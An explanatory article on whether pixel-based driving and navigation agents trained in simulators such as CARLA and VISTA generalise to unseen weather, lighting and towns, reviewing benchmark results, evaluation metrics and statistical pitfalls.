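# Whether agents trained from pixels in simulated 3D worlds generalise to new weather, lighting and maps

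## How an agent that acts from camera images is tested on unseen conditions

Visual generalisation is the ability of an agent that acts from camera images to keep doing its task when the scene changes. Researchers study it mostly in simulators. They train an agent to drive a car, find a bed in a house or move things with a robot arm, then change the weather, the light, the wall materials or the whole map and measure how much its performance drops. Simulators suit these experiments because they can replay the same street with only the sun's position changed, which no test on a real road can do.

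These tests evaluate a pixel policy, a learned function that takes camera images, sometimes with the vehicle's speed or a command such as "turn left", and outputs actions such as a steering angle. There are three common ways to train one. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy an expert, who may be a human driver or a program that reads the simulator's internal data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent learns without an expert by trying actions and shifting towards those that earn more reward, for instance for each metre it gets closer to the goal. A world-model agent also learns from experience, but it learns to predict what will follow each action and uses those predictions to plan, or to practise without running the simulator.

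Five simulators account for most of the experiments. CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017, *CARLA*) is an open-source city-driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Its first release had two hand-built towns and 18 combinations of light and weather. VISTA uses recordings of real drives to synthesise camera views from positions the recording car never occupied (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *VISTA 2.0*). AI2-THOR simulates the insides of homes, and ProcTHOR generates houses for it automatically. Habitat renders 3D scans of buildings from a first-person view. ViZDoom runs the first-person shooter Doom, whose crude graphics let agents train in thousands of mazes with little compute.

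The limits of these simulated worlds affect the results. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of driving models that fail at ordinary turns, excludes CARLA's benchmarks on the grounds that game-engine images and a small number of scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator. That objection is stronger when predicting how well a car will drive in a real city than when testing whether a policy that learned one simulated town can handle another.

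### What changes when the weather changes

"New conditions" covers very different things, and a bit of notation keeps them apart. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of acting over time in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The contextual version adds a variable c, the context, which stays fixed for a whole episode and settles the weather, the light, the objects and the map. With s for the true state of the world and a for the action:

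- the agent sees the image o = g_c(s);
- the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P_c(s′ | s, a);
- the context also sets the reward and the places where an episode can start.

In most pixel experiments the agent gets no label for c, so it has to infer conditions such as fog from the image. The experimenter trains the agent only in a set of training contexts, then scores it in a set of test contexts with no further training, which is called zero-shot testing. An agent with memory may still adjust within a single episode.

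Move the sun and only g_c changes. The road runs where it ran, the car answers the wheel as before, and the best action in every state is the one it always was. A driver that read s directly from the simulator would lose nothing at all. So when a pixel policy fails under new light, it has tied its actions to some feature of the image that the task did not require. (There is one exception. At night some of the information may simply be missing from the image, and then even an ideal policy would do worse. An agent that trained at night gives a fairer standard of comparison than one that trained at noon.)

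A new map changes which actions are right, whereas new lighting does not. Walls and junctions are in different places, so the same action from the same coordinates leads somewhere new, and the old route to the goal may run into a house. The transitions P_c change along with the images, and a policy that has memorised "left at the second corner" will fail even if it recognises every wall perfectly. In their driving example, Kirk and colleagues count a new location as a change in the starting states instead of the transitions, but the right actions differ under either classification.

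Rain can affect both the observation and the transitions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe CARLA's weather in terms of sun, sky colour, fog, cloud, precipitation and puddles, all of which change the image. A simulator that also reduces grip on wet roads changes P_c, because the same brake pressure then stops the car later. Kirk and colleagues classify weather and light as part of the observation and road surface as part of the transitions. Readers of a result about "rain" therefore need to know whether the simulator changed the image, the grip or both.

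Researchers tend to test agents on changes that are easy to build. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogue, 29 vary the observation and 19 vary the dynamics, but only one varies the dynamics alone. They say this is because changing how a simulator renders a scene takes less work than building an engine with adjustable physics.

### The gap, and how far outside training a test lies

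The usual measure of what an agent loses is the generalisation gap, its average score in the training contexts minus its average score in the test contexts:

gap = score(C_train) − score(C_test)

When the score is a success rate (the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task), the gap between training and unseen conditions is measured in percentage points. Dividing the gap by the training score gives the relative drop, which can rank agents in the opposite order. An agent that falls from 90% to 60% loses 30 points, a third of its training score, while one that falls from 40% to 20% loses 20 points, half of its training score. A statement that an agent "dropped by 30%" could refer to either measure.

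Kirk and colleagues warn against relying only on the gap between training and test performance. An agent that acts at random fails equally everywhere, so its gap is zero. The test conditions may also be easier than the training ones, which shrinks the gap or even makes it negative. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting test performance as the main figure, with the gap beside it.

A test's difficulty depends a good deal on where the held-out value lies relative to the training values. Suppose an agent trains with the sun at 20, 30, 50 and 60 degrees above the horizon. A test at 40 degrees lies between familiar values (interpolation), and a test at 5 degrees lies beyond them (extrapolation). If every training episode with rain also had a high sun, rain under a low sun is a new combination of familiar values. The agent can fail on it even if low suns and wet roads were each common in training,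 because it had no chance to learn that rain and sun height are independent.

Some factors, such as floor material or town, have no order, so no value lies between two others and any unseen value counts as beyond the training range. Kirk and colleagues, following earlier work by Ke and others, expect interpolation on an ordered factor to be easiest, followed by new combinations, then extrapolation on an ordered factor, and finally unseen values of an unordered factor. This ranking is based on argument rather than measurement. It also concerns the simulator's settings, and a small change in a setting can change the image a lot, as when a low sun begins to glare off a wet road.

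In procedural generation, a program builds each map from a random number. A held-out number produces a maze or house that the agent has never entered, but that comes from the same generator as its training maps. Such a map is unseen but still in-distribution (ID), meaning that it is of the kind the agent trained in. A night drive is out-of-distribution (OOD) for an agent trained only by day. In Procgen, a set of video games that Kirk and colleagues use as their running example, agents train on 200 fixed levels and then play levels from the generator's full range. This test can show that an agent memorised its 200 levels, but not whether colour, layout or enemies caused its failures, because one random number sets them all. The experimenter needs separate control over each factor to find the cause.

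*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that trains each agent in one fixed scene, then tests it separately on changes in appearance, lighting, camera position and scene structure. The agent never sees any of these factors vary during training, so its drop in performance in the tests is due partly to this narrow training and partly to the algorithm.

### Why letting the agent drive is the harsher test

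An easy way to test a driving policy is to show it recorded images of an expert's drive and count how often it picks the expert's action. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine which images it sees next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that each scene a driver meets results from the driver's earlier actions, including errors.

A policy can do much worse when it steers than when it is tested on recorded images. Let ε be the chance that it picks a wrong action on an image from the expert's drive, and let T be the number of steps. On recorded images, the expected number of mistakes is Tε. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.2, or an average of one mistake in every five drives. When the policy is steering, a wrong action takes the car somewhere the expert never went, where unfamiliar images make another mistake more likely. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the penalty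 at each step is at most 1, the policy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, which is 40 for the same drive.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the policy never recovers and loses all T−t+1 remaining steps, including step t. Multiplying the chance by the number of lost steps and summing over all t gives an expected loss of at most T²ε or T, whichever is smaller. In the example, the expected loss is about 19 steps. About 18% of drives contain a mistake, and those drives lose an average of about 104 of their 200 steps.

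Real driving is often more forgiving than the quadratic bound implies. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that this bound is tight, meaning that the cost does grow quadratically in some problems. They also prove a milder bound, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always steer back to the lane for a total cost of 5, the bound for the example falls to 1. However, ε must now be the error rate on the images the policy itself reaches. Their method, DAgger, collects those images by letting the policy drive, then trains it on the actions the expert says it should have taken at each point.

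*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) further weakens the pessimistic reading. It shows that an agent trained to copy an expert with a logarithmic loss can fall short of that expert by an amount that grows only linearly with episode length. The theorem requires a deterministic expert, one policy shared across all time steps, and a class of policies that contains the expert. It also compares the learner with the expert in the environment that supplied the demonstrations, so the guarantee does not cover tests in held-out weather.

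If new light raises the error rate ε from 0.001 to 0.002, a test on recorded images shows only one extra mistake in a thousand, which is easy to overlook, but the worst-case cost of a 200-step drive rises from 40 to 80. A car that has drifted off course under a strange sky also faces images that are unfamiliar in both light and viewpoint. The copying bound does not apply to RL agents, because they learn from the states their own actions lead to, but in a new scene their mistakes still affect the situations they face next.

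Experiments support the warning about recorded images. For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of steering networks in CARLA and compared each network's prediction error with how well it drove. The correlation was weak, and one network could drive far better than another with the same error. Error on images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the side predicted driving better than error on the forward view alone. This fits the explanation above, since a side camera shows roughly what a car sees after it has begun to veer.

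Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with newer systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Among seven driving models, the one whose predicted path was closest to the expert's had the second-worst closed-loop score in CARLA, 37.72 out of 100. The model with the best score, 65.89, had a larger path error. A different measure based on recorded data, which checks the predicted path for collisions, road edges and progress, was a better predictor. Its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90 across eight models. But eight models is a small sample, and the figures came from published papers rather than new runs. A closed-loop test is still safer evidence for claims about held-out conditions.

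### How many episodes, seeds and maps

Closed-loop tests are slow, so samples tend to be small. Dosovitskiy and colleagues state 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and weather group, and Codevilla and colleagues also use 25 trials per evaluation. Suppose an agent succeeds in 21 of 25, or 84%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

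with p = 0.84, n = 25 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from about 65% to 94%. If the same agent then succeeds in 17 of 25 episodes under new weather, the gap is 16 points, but a rough 95% interval for that gap stretches from −7 to 39. The weather may have cost the agent a great deal or nothing. Ten times as many episodes would narrow the first interval to about 79% to 88%. Using the same starting points in both conditions helps too, because easy and hard starts then no longer fall unevenly between them.

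Testing one agent over a thousand episodes measures that agent very precisely but reveals little about the method that trained it. Training begins from random numbers, so two runs of the same method with different seeds produce different agents. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained eight types of agent in ProcTHOR houses, with five seeds in each of five houses. Five of the 25 DreamerV3 agents, which use a world model, never learned even the house they trained in. A study with a single seed could have included one of those failed runs or none of them.

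Maps raise the same problem, often in a worse form. When Srivastava and colleagues changed only the walls, floors and ceilings, average success fell from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another. The types of agent and the kind of change were the same in both, so testing just one of these houses would have suggested either a small effect or a very large one.

If the variation between maps, seeds and episodes is roughly independent, the uncertainty of an average score follows

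variance ≈ σ²_map/M + σ²_seed/K + σ²_episode/N

for M maps, K seeds and N episodes in all, where each σ is the spread from that source. Extra episodes shrink only the last term. Say that success varies by 20 points from map to map. A test on one unseen map then has a standard error of at least 20 points as an estimate for unseen maps in general, however long it runs, and with five maps that floor drops to about 9. CARLA's first release offered one town for training and one for testing, so the M in its new-town results is 1.

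## Unseen weather and unseen towns in the CARLA driving simulator

Much of the research on unseen driving conditions goes back to an experiment from CARLA's first release. In 2017, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained three kinds of driver in one town under four kinds of weather, then tested them in a second town, in two other kinds of weather, and in both at once. On long routes, the new weather barely lowered the success rates of the two better drivers, while the new town cut them by more than half.

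### The 2017 experiment

The driving agents trained in Town 1, which has 2.9 km of road, and drove in Town 2, which has 1.4 km, only during tests. The training weather conditions were a clear day, a clear sunset, daytime rain and a day just after rain. The held-out conditions were a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset.

The drivers were tested on four tasks. In "Straight" the goal is straight ahead, in "One turn" it is one turn away, and in "Navigation" it can be anywhere in town. The roads are empty in these three tasks, and the fourth adds cars and pedestrians to Navigation. At each junction, a route planner gives the driver a direction, either to turn or to go straight on. A trip succeeds if the car reaches the goal within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h. Drivers may ignore traffic lights, and a collision does not end the trip.

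The first driver was a modular pipeline, which splits driving into separate parts. A network labels each pixel as road, lane marking, pavement, moving object or other scenery. Hand-written rules then choose a path, and a controller steers along it. The labelling network learned from 2,500 images of Town 1.

The imitation agent learned from about 14 hours of driving. A program that could read the simulator's internal data did four fifths of the driving, and a human did the rest. Dosovitskiy and colleagues nudged the steering at random during recording so that the data included recoveries, and they altered the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness of the images during training. The RL agent practised for the equivalent of 12 days without these image changes.

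The percentages of successful trips were:

| Task | Driver | Training conditions | New weather | New town | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Pipeline | 98 | 100 | 92 | 50 |
| | Imitation | 95 | 98 | 97 | 80 |
| | RL | 89 | 86 | 74 | 68 |
| One turn | Pipeline | 82 | 95 | 61 | 50 |
| | Imitation | 89 | 90 | 59 | 48 |
| | RL | 34 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Navigation | Pipeline | 80 | 94 | 24 | 47 |
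| | Imitation | 86 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| | RL | 14 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Navigation with traffic | Pipeline | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
| | Imitation | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| | RL | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

On Navigation, the imitation agent's generalisation gap was 2 percentage points for new weather and 46 for the new town. The sample size is slightly unclear, because the stated 25 episodes per condition can only produce multiples of 4%, and the table contains values such as 95 and 59. If 25 episodes were run in each weather, there were 100 in the training weathers and 50 in the held-out ones, which fits every imitation and RL figure. Rough 95% intervals would then be 34 to 58 points for the town gap and −10 to 14 for the weather gap. So the town gap is much too large to be chance, while a modest loss from new weather could have gone unnoticed.

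The success rates also understate how much worse the imitation agent drove in Town 2, because the routes there were shorter. Navigation routes averaged 770 m in Town 1 and 360 m in Town 2. Suppose that failures strike at a constant rate λ per kilometre, so that the chance of completing a route of d kilometres is

p = e^(−λd), which gives λ = −ln(p)/d

With p = 0.86 and d = 0.77, λ is about 0.2 failures per kilometre. With p = 0.40 and d = 0.36, it is about 2.5, or 13 times as many. This estimate is crude because some trips fail by running out of time, but collisions show a similar increase. On the task with traffic, the imitation agent hit a fixed object every 5.38 km in training conditions and every 0.40 km in the new town.

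The imitation agent's success fell in Town 2 mainly on routes with turns. On the Straight task, it did as well there as in Town 1, so unfamiliar buildings did not stop it from keeping to its lane. On routes with a single turn, its success rate was 89% in Town 1 but 59% in Town 2. It may have learned to recognise Town 1's junctions during training. Even at an average of 10 km/h, its 14 hours of training driving would cover 140 km, nearly 50 times the length of the town's roads.

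The pipeline fell from 80% on Navigation in Town 1 to 24% in Town 2, a larger drop than the imitation agent's. Memorised turns cannot explain this, because the pipeline uses the same turning rules at every junction. Its controller settings came from Town 1, but the likelier cause is its labelling network, which was trained only on that town. The gap between towns seems to come partly from new surfaces and objects and partly from new road layouts. Town 2 changed all of these together, whereas Fail2Drive, a later benchmark, puts unfamiliar objects on familiar roads.

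### Whether varied training weather explains the result

Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the contrast to what varied during training. The agents saw four weathers but only one town, so they could learn to handle changes in weather but not changes in town. If so, training in more towns should narrow the gap. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because all the agents trained in the same four weathers and the same town. A proper test compares an agent trained in one weather with an agent trained in several, as Müller and colleagues later did.

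The RL agent's results suggest that training in varied weather was not enough for it to generalise to new weather. It trained in the same four weathers, yet its success rate in new weather fell from 34% to 16% on One turn and from 14% to 2% on Navigation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues think it may have generalised poorly because it was trained without augmentation (altering the training images) or dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). If so, some of the imitation agent's steadiness in new weather may come from augmentation rather than varied weather. The pipeline's labelling network was also trained without augmentation, but it was built on a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, which could have had a similar effect.

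The held-out weathers also resemble the training ones. A cloudy day is similar to a day just after rain, and soft rain at sunset combines conditions the agents had already seen separately: rain by day and a low sun in clear weather. The experiment included no fog, snow or night.

They may even have been easier. On Navigation in Town 1, the pipeline did 14 points better in the new weathers than in the training weathers, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues put down to the particular choice of weathers. All three drivers also did better on Navigation in Town 2 when the weather was new as well. The imitation agent rose from 40% to 44% and the pipeline from 24% to 47%. (The imitation agent's short trips went the other way, from 97% to 80% on Straight.)

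With town and weather both new, the pipeline succeeded on 50% of Straight trips, 50% of One turn, 47% of Navigation and 44% of Navigation with traffic, averaged over two weathers. Tasks that differ so much in difficulty should not produce such similar scores. The pipeline may have driven well in one weather and hardly at all in the other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues do not publish separate scores for the two weathers, but they describe the pipeline's performance as all or nothing. Its driving rules cannot work when its labelling network fails to find the road.

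New weather can also make an agent drive worse with little change in its success rate. In traffic, the imitation agent's success rate fell only from 83% to 82%, but it hit other cars every 1.86 km on average instead of every 3.26 km. It hit pedestrians less often, so the evidence is mixed, and these averages are based on few collisions.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CIRL*, tested harder weather in the same two towns. Their agent first copies recorded driving, as the 2017 imitation agent did, and then improves by RL for about 12 hours of simulated driving. It trained in the same four weathers. Its success on Navigation in five weathers outside that set was:

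| Held-out weather | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy noon | 92% | 95% |
| Moderate rain at noon | 96% | 52% |
| Cloudy sunset | 96% | 85% |
| Wet, cloudy sunset | 64% | 90% |
| Hard rain at sunset | 56% | 5% |

The agent scored 93% in its training conditions but 37 points lower in hard rain at sunset, even on roads it knew. Its average in Town 1 over four weathers, including hard rain at sunset, was 87%, which obscures this drop. Liang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor visibility, and heavy rain may well hide the road from any camera. Since no agent trained in hard rain at sunset, these figures can't show how much of the loss was avoidable. Visibility does not explain why the wet, cloudy sunset gave a better result in the unfamiliar town.

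Hard rain and the new town together reduced the agent's success more than their separate effects would predict. In the training weathers, moving from Town 1 to Town 2 cut its success rate from 93% to 53%, which is 57% of the original rate. Hard rain at sunset in Town 1 cut it to 60% of the original rate. If the two effects multiplied, the agent would complete about 32% of its routes in Town 2 under hard rain. It completed 5%, a shortfall that testing each factor separately would not have revealed.

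### How later agents saturated the original test

Adding RL after imitation improved Liang and colleagues' results in the new town but did not close the gap with training conditions. On Navigation, their agent scored 93% in training conditions and 53% in Town 2, compared with 86% and 40% for the 2017 imitation agent. The gap therefore shrank from 46 points to 40, and with traffic it shrank from 45 to 41. The clearest gain came when town and weather were both new, where Navigation success rose from 44% to 68%. More practice in Town 1 did not help much. When the RL phase was extended from 300,000 to 500,000 steps, success on One turn in Town 2 went from 71% to 68%. Liang and colleagues suggest training in a wider range of scenes instead.

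Two systems from 2019 completed almost every route in the original test. *Learning by Cheating*, by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, trains a teacher to drive using the simulator's true data, then trains a student to copy the teacher from camera images alone. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), compares an RL agent with that student in the training weathers. Both agents succeeded on every trip in Town 1 and on at least 98% of trips for each task in Town 2. Earlier agents had levelled off at around 70% on Navigation in Town 2, and the 2017 RL agent had reached 3%.

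These results suggest that an agent can cope with a new town without training in several. The benchmark provides only Town 1 for training, and if both systems trained only there, better training in a single town was enough for these routes. The comparison with 2017 is inexact because the 2019 scores come from a newer version of CARLA, with different graphics and physics.

The gap between towns reappeared in heavier traffic. The NoCrash benchmark (2019) keeps the two towns and adds three levels of traffic. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent scored 100% in Town 1 and 99% in Town 2 on empty roads, 96% and 87% in regular traffic, and 70% and 42% in dense traffic. The change of town therefore lowered its score by 1, 9 and 28 percentage points respectively. A score near 100% on the old test shows that the agent can handle Town 2's empty roads, but it is little evidence that the agent can handle the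 same streets when they are crowded.

Toromanoff and colleagues trained the image network separately from the driving policy. The network first learned to label pixels, recognise the state of traffic lights and estimate the car's position in its lane, using correct labels from the simulator. They then froze it and used RL to train only the layers that choose actions. When they trained the whole network by RL alone, the agents crossed fewer than 10% of junctions, even in the town where they had trained. The reward signal seems too weak to train a large network to interpret images, which may also help explain the poor performance of the 2017 RL agent.

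They also varied the number of training towns, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues had only proposed. One agent trained in Town05 alone, a large American-style town with mostly multi-lane roads. Another trained in three towns, two American in style and one European. Traffic lights stand on the far side of the junction in the American towns, and on the near side in the European ones. Each test drive had ten junctions, and the score was the share of them that the agent crossed:

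| Training | Unseen European-style town | Unseen American-style town |
|---|---|---|
| Town05 only | 2.4% | 42.6% |
| Three towns | 58.4% | 36.2% |

Adding towns to the training set greatly improved results in the European-style town but did not improve them in the American-style one. This supports a narrower version of the 2017 explanation, in which variety helps when it covers the feature that will change. The training set included only one European town, so a single example was apparently enough to change the result there. The three-town agent may have had less practice in each town, which could explain its slightly lower score in the American-style one.

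The position of the lights may not be the whole reason for the 2.4%. Running a red light did not end a test drive, so a car that overlooked every light could still have crossed junctions. Either the agent stopped and never set off again, or something else about the European roads made it fail, and the published score does not show which. The Town05 agent also did much worse in the other unseen town than in Town05, where the best agent of that kind crossed 75.8% of junctions. Toromanoff and colleagues had picked Town05 as the hardest map available, so the new town was probably not harder in itself.

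### Two training towns, two unseen towns and no change of weather

In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained agents in Town05 and Town06 and tested them in Town03 and Town04, always at noon under a clear sky with no other road users. They kept these conditions fixed to isolate the effect of road layout, although buildings and surfaces can still differ between towns.

All the agents build on DreamerV3, a world-model method that compresses the camera images so far into a hidden state and predicts how that state will change. Khanzada and Kwon add two losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. Both act on a "semantic feature" computed from the hidden state. The policy uses the hidden state but not this feature, so the losses can help only by changing the hidden state.

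One added loss asks the model to predict the content of future images. A frozen encoder called OpenCLIP, which learned from pairs of pictures and captions, turns each camera image into a list of 512 numbers known as an embedding. Images with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, even when their pixels differ. Starting from time t, the model predicts the embeddings v of the next five images, given the actions the car took. The loss is

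L_sem = average over h = 1, …, 5 of [1 − cos(v̂_(t+h), v_(t+h))]

where v̂ is the prediction and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. The predictor also receives a running average of what the camera has shown in the episode, so the semantic feature has less need to store the general look of the town. The five steps cover only a quarter of a second, in which a car at 17 km/h moves about 1.2 m. The loss probably teaches the hidden state to contain what OpenCLIP recognises in the current scene more than it teaches any long-range foresight.

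The other loss discourages the semantic feature from encoding which town the car is in. A small classifier tries to tell Town05 from Town06 using only that feature, and its loss, L_adv, is high when it assigns a low probability to the right town. Ordinary training would change the feature to make the classifier's task easier. A gradient-reversal layer prevents this. It passes the feature to the classifier unchanged, but multiplies the training signal on its way back by −γ, where γ is a positive number. The classifier therefore gets better at recognising the town while the feature changes to make recognition harder. If the feature wins, the classifier can only guess, and its loss settles at ln 2, or about 0.69. The full training objective is

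L = L_world model + 0.3 L_sem + 1.0 L_adv

Khanzada and Kwon acknowledge that having only two training towns limits this method, because the feature may lose the differences between Town05 and Town06 and still respond badly to something that appears only in Town03.

The success rates were:

| Agent | Town03 | Town04 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DreamerV3 | 5.3% | 33.4% |
| With image augmentation | 29.6% | 80.0% |
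| With town-adversarial training on the main state | 28.3% | 82.5% |
| With the extra branch but neither loss | 10.5% | 54.7% |
| With embedding prediction only | 12.5% | 53.4% |
| With both losses | 36.6% | 85.6% |
| With both losses and a town classifier on the running average | 8.2% | 56.9% |

The full method has the highest success rate in both towns, but simple image augmentation achieves most of its improvement over plain DreamerV3. Random changes to brightness, contrast, blur and noise raise success in Town04 from 33.4% to 80.0%, and the full method adds another 5.6 points. An effect this large is surprising because the study holds the weather fixed. Changing an image's brightness doesn't teach an agent about new junctions, so some of plain DreamerV3's drop in success in the unseen towns must have come from their appearance.

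Khanzada and Kwon's ablations, which remove or add one part at a time, do not show that either loss works alone. Embedding prediction does no better than the extra branch with both losses switched off. Town-adversarial training on the semantic feature alone fails on every test route in both towns. Agents whose policy takes the semantic feature as direct input also do badly, with at most 3.1% success in Town03. Khanzada and Kwon conclude that the two losses complement each other.

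One agent in the table has an extra branch that has no loss and does not feed the policy. As Khanzada and Kwon describe the design, this branch should not affect the driving, yet in Town04 the agent scores 21 points higher than plain DreamerV3. Either the two agents differ in some way that the description leaves out, or results vary between training runs by far more than the published spread of one to two points. If they vary that much, the full method's 3-point lead over the next best agent in Town04 is very weak evidence that it drives better.

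The sample also differs between versions of the paper. One version describes three seeds and eight test routes per town, and another describes five seeds and six routes. For the other agents in the table, the average over the six routes is within about 1.5 points of the published success rate. For the full method in Town03, the harder town, the average is 43% but the published rate is 36.6%. The full method leads on either figure, but its score in Town03 is uncertain by several points.

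The generalisation gap cannot be calculated, because Khanzada and Kwon used success in Town05 and Town06 to choose which version of each agent to test but do not publish those scores. An agent that completes 36.6% of routes in Town03 may have driven much better in its training towns, or it may have driven poorly there too.

### Why Town03 was so much harder than Town04

Results for individual routes explain part of the 49-point difference. Plain DreamerV3 did better in Town04 than in Town03 only because two of the six Town04 routes were so easy that it completed them every time. It almost never completed the other four, and it did no better in Town03, where no route was that easy.

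Without the two easy routes, the full method still averages about 79% in Town04, against 43% across the six Town03 routes, so easy routes do not account for its results. It also kept closer to the intended path in Town04, with an average error of 0.57 m, compared with 1.08 m in Town03. This may be because Town04's test routes resemble the training routes more closely, but Khanzada and Kwon do not measure how similar the towns are.

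With so few routes, a different selection could also change which agent looks best. In Town03, the agent with image augmentation completed two routes 98% and 74% of the time and never completed the other four. The full method completed all six at least sometimes, with success rates from 23% to 69%, but did worse on the two that the augmentation agent could complete. In Town04, augmentation beat the full method by 96% to 40% on one route and lost by 0% to 89% on another. The routes are also short. The full method's car covered about 100 m per episode in Town04, roughly the length of the Straight task in Town 2.

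The agent may also fail because it does not know where to go. The 2017 drivers received a command at each junction, but this agent gets no command, map or goal. It can learn which way to turn at the junctions on a training route. At a new junction with several open roads, the camera image does not show which one the experimenter intends, so even a perfect driver would have to guess.

The scoring then counts a wrong guess as bad driving. An episode ends once the car has been more than 1.8 m to the side of the intended path for three seconds while still on the road. Khanzada and Kwon call this a wrong-lane failure. It is the most common failure in Town04 and one of the two main ones in Town03. A car that legally turns onto another street also triggers it. If Town03's routes pass through more open junctions than Town04's, some of the difference between the towns would come from missing directions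 rather than a failure to generalise. Researchers could measure how much by giving the agent a turn command at each junction, as the 2017 experiment did.

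## Scene, season, weather, daylight and traffic changed one at a time

A new town in CARLA changes many things at once. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tried to measure the effect of each kind of change separately. They described each driving condition by five factors and tested policies in conditions that differed from training in one, two or three of them. On average, moving from the countryside to the city reduced performance by about 31%, as did moving from day to night. Unfamiliar road users reduced it by about 10% and rain by about 7%. Policies that used pretrained image encoders lost far less performance than policies trained from scratch. The evidence for the encoders' advantage is much stronger than the evidence for the ranking of factors, because of how the simulator makes its images.

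### How VISTA replays a recorded drive

The experiments ran in VISTA, the simulator based on recorded drives. Amini and colleagues describe four steps that repeat throughout an episode:

1. Move the virtual car according to its steering and speed.
2. Find the recorded frame whose camera position is closest to the car.
3. Use an estimate of depth to project that frame's pixels into three dimensions.
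4. Render the scene again from the virtual car's position.

In *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021) recorded drives at about 30 km/h. They added other cars by placing 3D models in the scene and matching their lighting to the photograph. The view gets worse as the virtual car moves sideways from the recorded path, so an episode ends if the car strays too far.

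VISTA's method produces more realistic images than a game engine, but it gives the experimenter less control. The experimenter cannot adjust the sun, so a night test needs a recording made at night, possibly on a different road with sharper bends or narrower lanes. The test may then change the driving task as well as the lighting.

### Five factors and sixteen conditions

The five factors are the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather (dry, rain or snow), the time of day (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). Mallak and Maalouf measure how far a test is from training by its Hamming distance, which is the number of factors that differ:

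k = number of factors on which the test condition and the training condition differ

Most of the policies were trained in the countryside on dry summer days with cars. The same setting at night is one change away (k = 1), and a city at night with animals is three changes away (k = 3). Each change adds one to k, whether it swaps cars for animals or day for night.

The factors allow 96 combinations, but the main results cover only 16, including the training condition. In the published tables, snow appears only in the countryside in winter, rain only in the city in summer, and night only in summer. A policy trained on dry summer days in the countryside is therefore never tested with rain or snow as the only change.

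The test for each condition has 100 episodes of 200 steps, at 30 steps a second, so an episode lasts less than seven seconds. At 30 km/h the car would cover about 56 m in that time. That is long enough to show whether a policy drifts out of its lane, but too short to show much about errors that build up slowly or how the policy handles the variety of a long drive.

Mallak and Maalouf define two scores: the share of the 200 steps that the car drives before failing, and the share of episodes it completes. They call their main results "success" without making clear which score they used. A share of 100 episodes would be a whole percentage, so a figure such as 60.6% is either an average over repeated runs or a share of steps.

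### What pretrained encoders add

Three of the networks learned to drive from scratch. The fully connected network treats the image as one long list of numbers. The convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. The vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch's description draws on the others.

Mallak and Maalouf then trained small ViTs on the output of frozen encoders instead of raw pixels. They used CLIP, the kind of encoder in Khanzada and Kwon's agents; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model.

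An encoder such as BLIP-2 normally produces one description of the whole image, which loses much of the information about where things are. Wang, Maalouf and colleagues (2023), in *Drive Anywhere*, found a way to extract one description per patch, and Mallak and Maalouf adopted it. Attention gives every patch a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. To describe one chosen patch, the method changes the score of each patch i to

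new score = old score + (1 − m_i) × r

where r is a large negative number, and m_i is 1 for the chosen patch and falls towards 0 for patches further away. Distant patches therefore receive almost no weight. Repeating this for every patch gives a grid of descriptions that preserves the layout of the scene.

The average scores of the policies that trained on 14 recordings were:

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All 15 tests | Time per decision |
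|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| ViT | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| ViT with DINO | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| ViT with CLIP | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| ViT with BLIP-2 | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

The CNN, the plain ViT and the BLIP-2 policy all scored 100% in their training conditions, so those scores did not predict the differences in the table. BLIP-2 features raised the ViT's average in unseen conditions by 31 percentage points. Both policies drove the same routes from the same random seeds, so the choice of roads cannot explain this gain.

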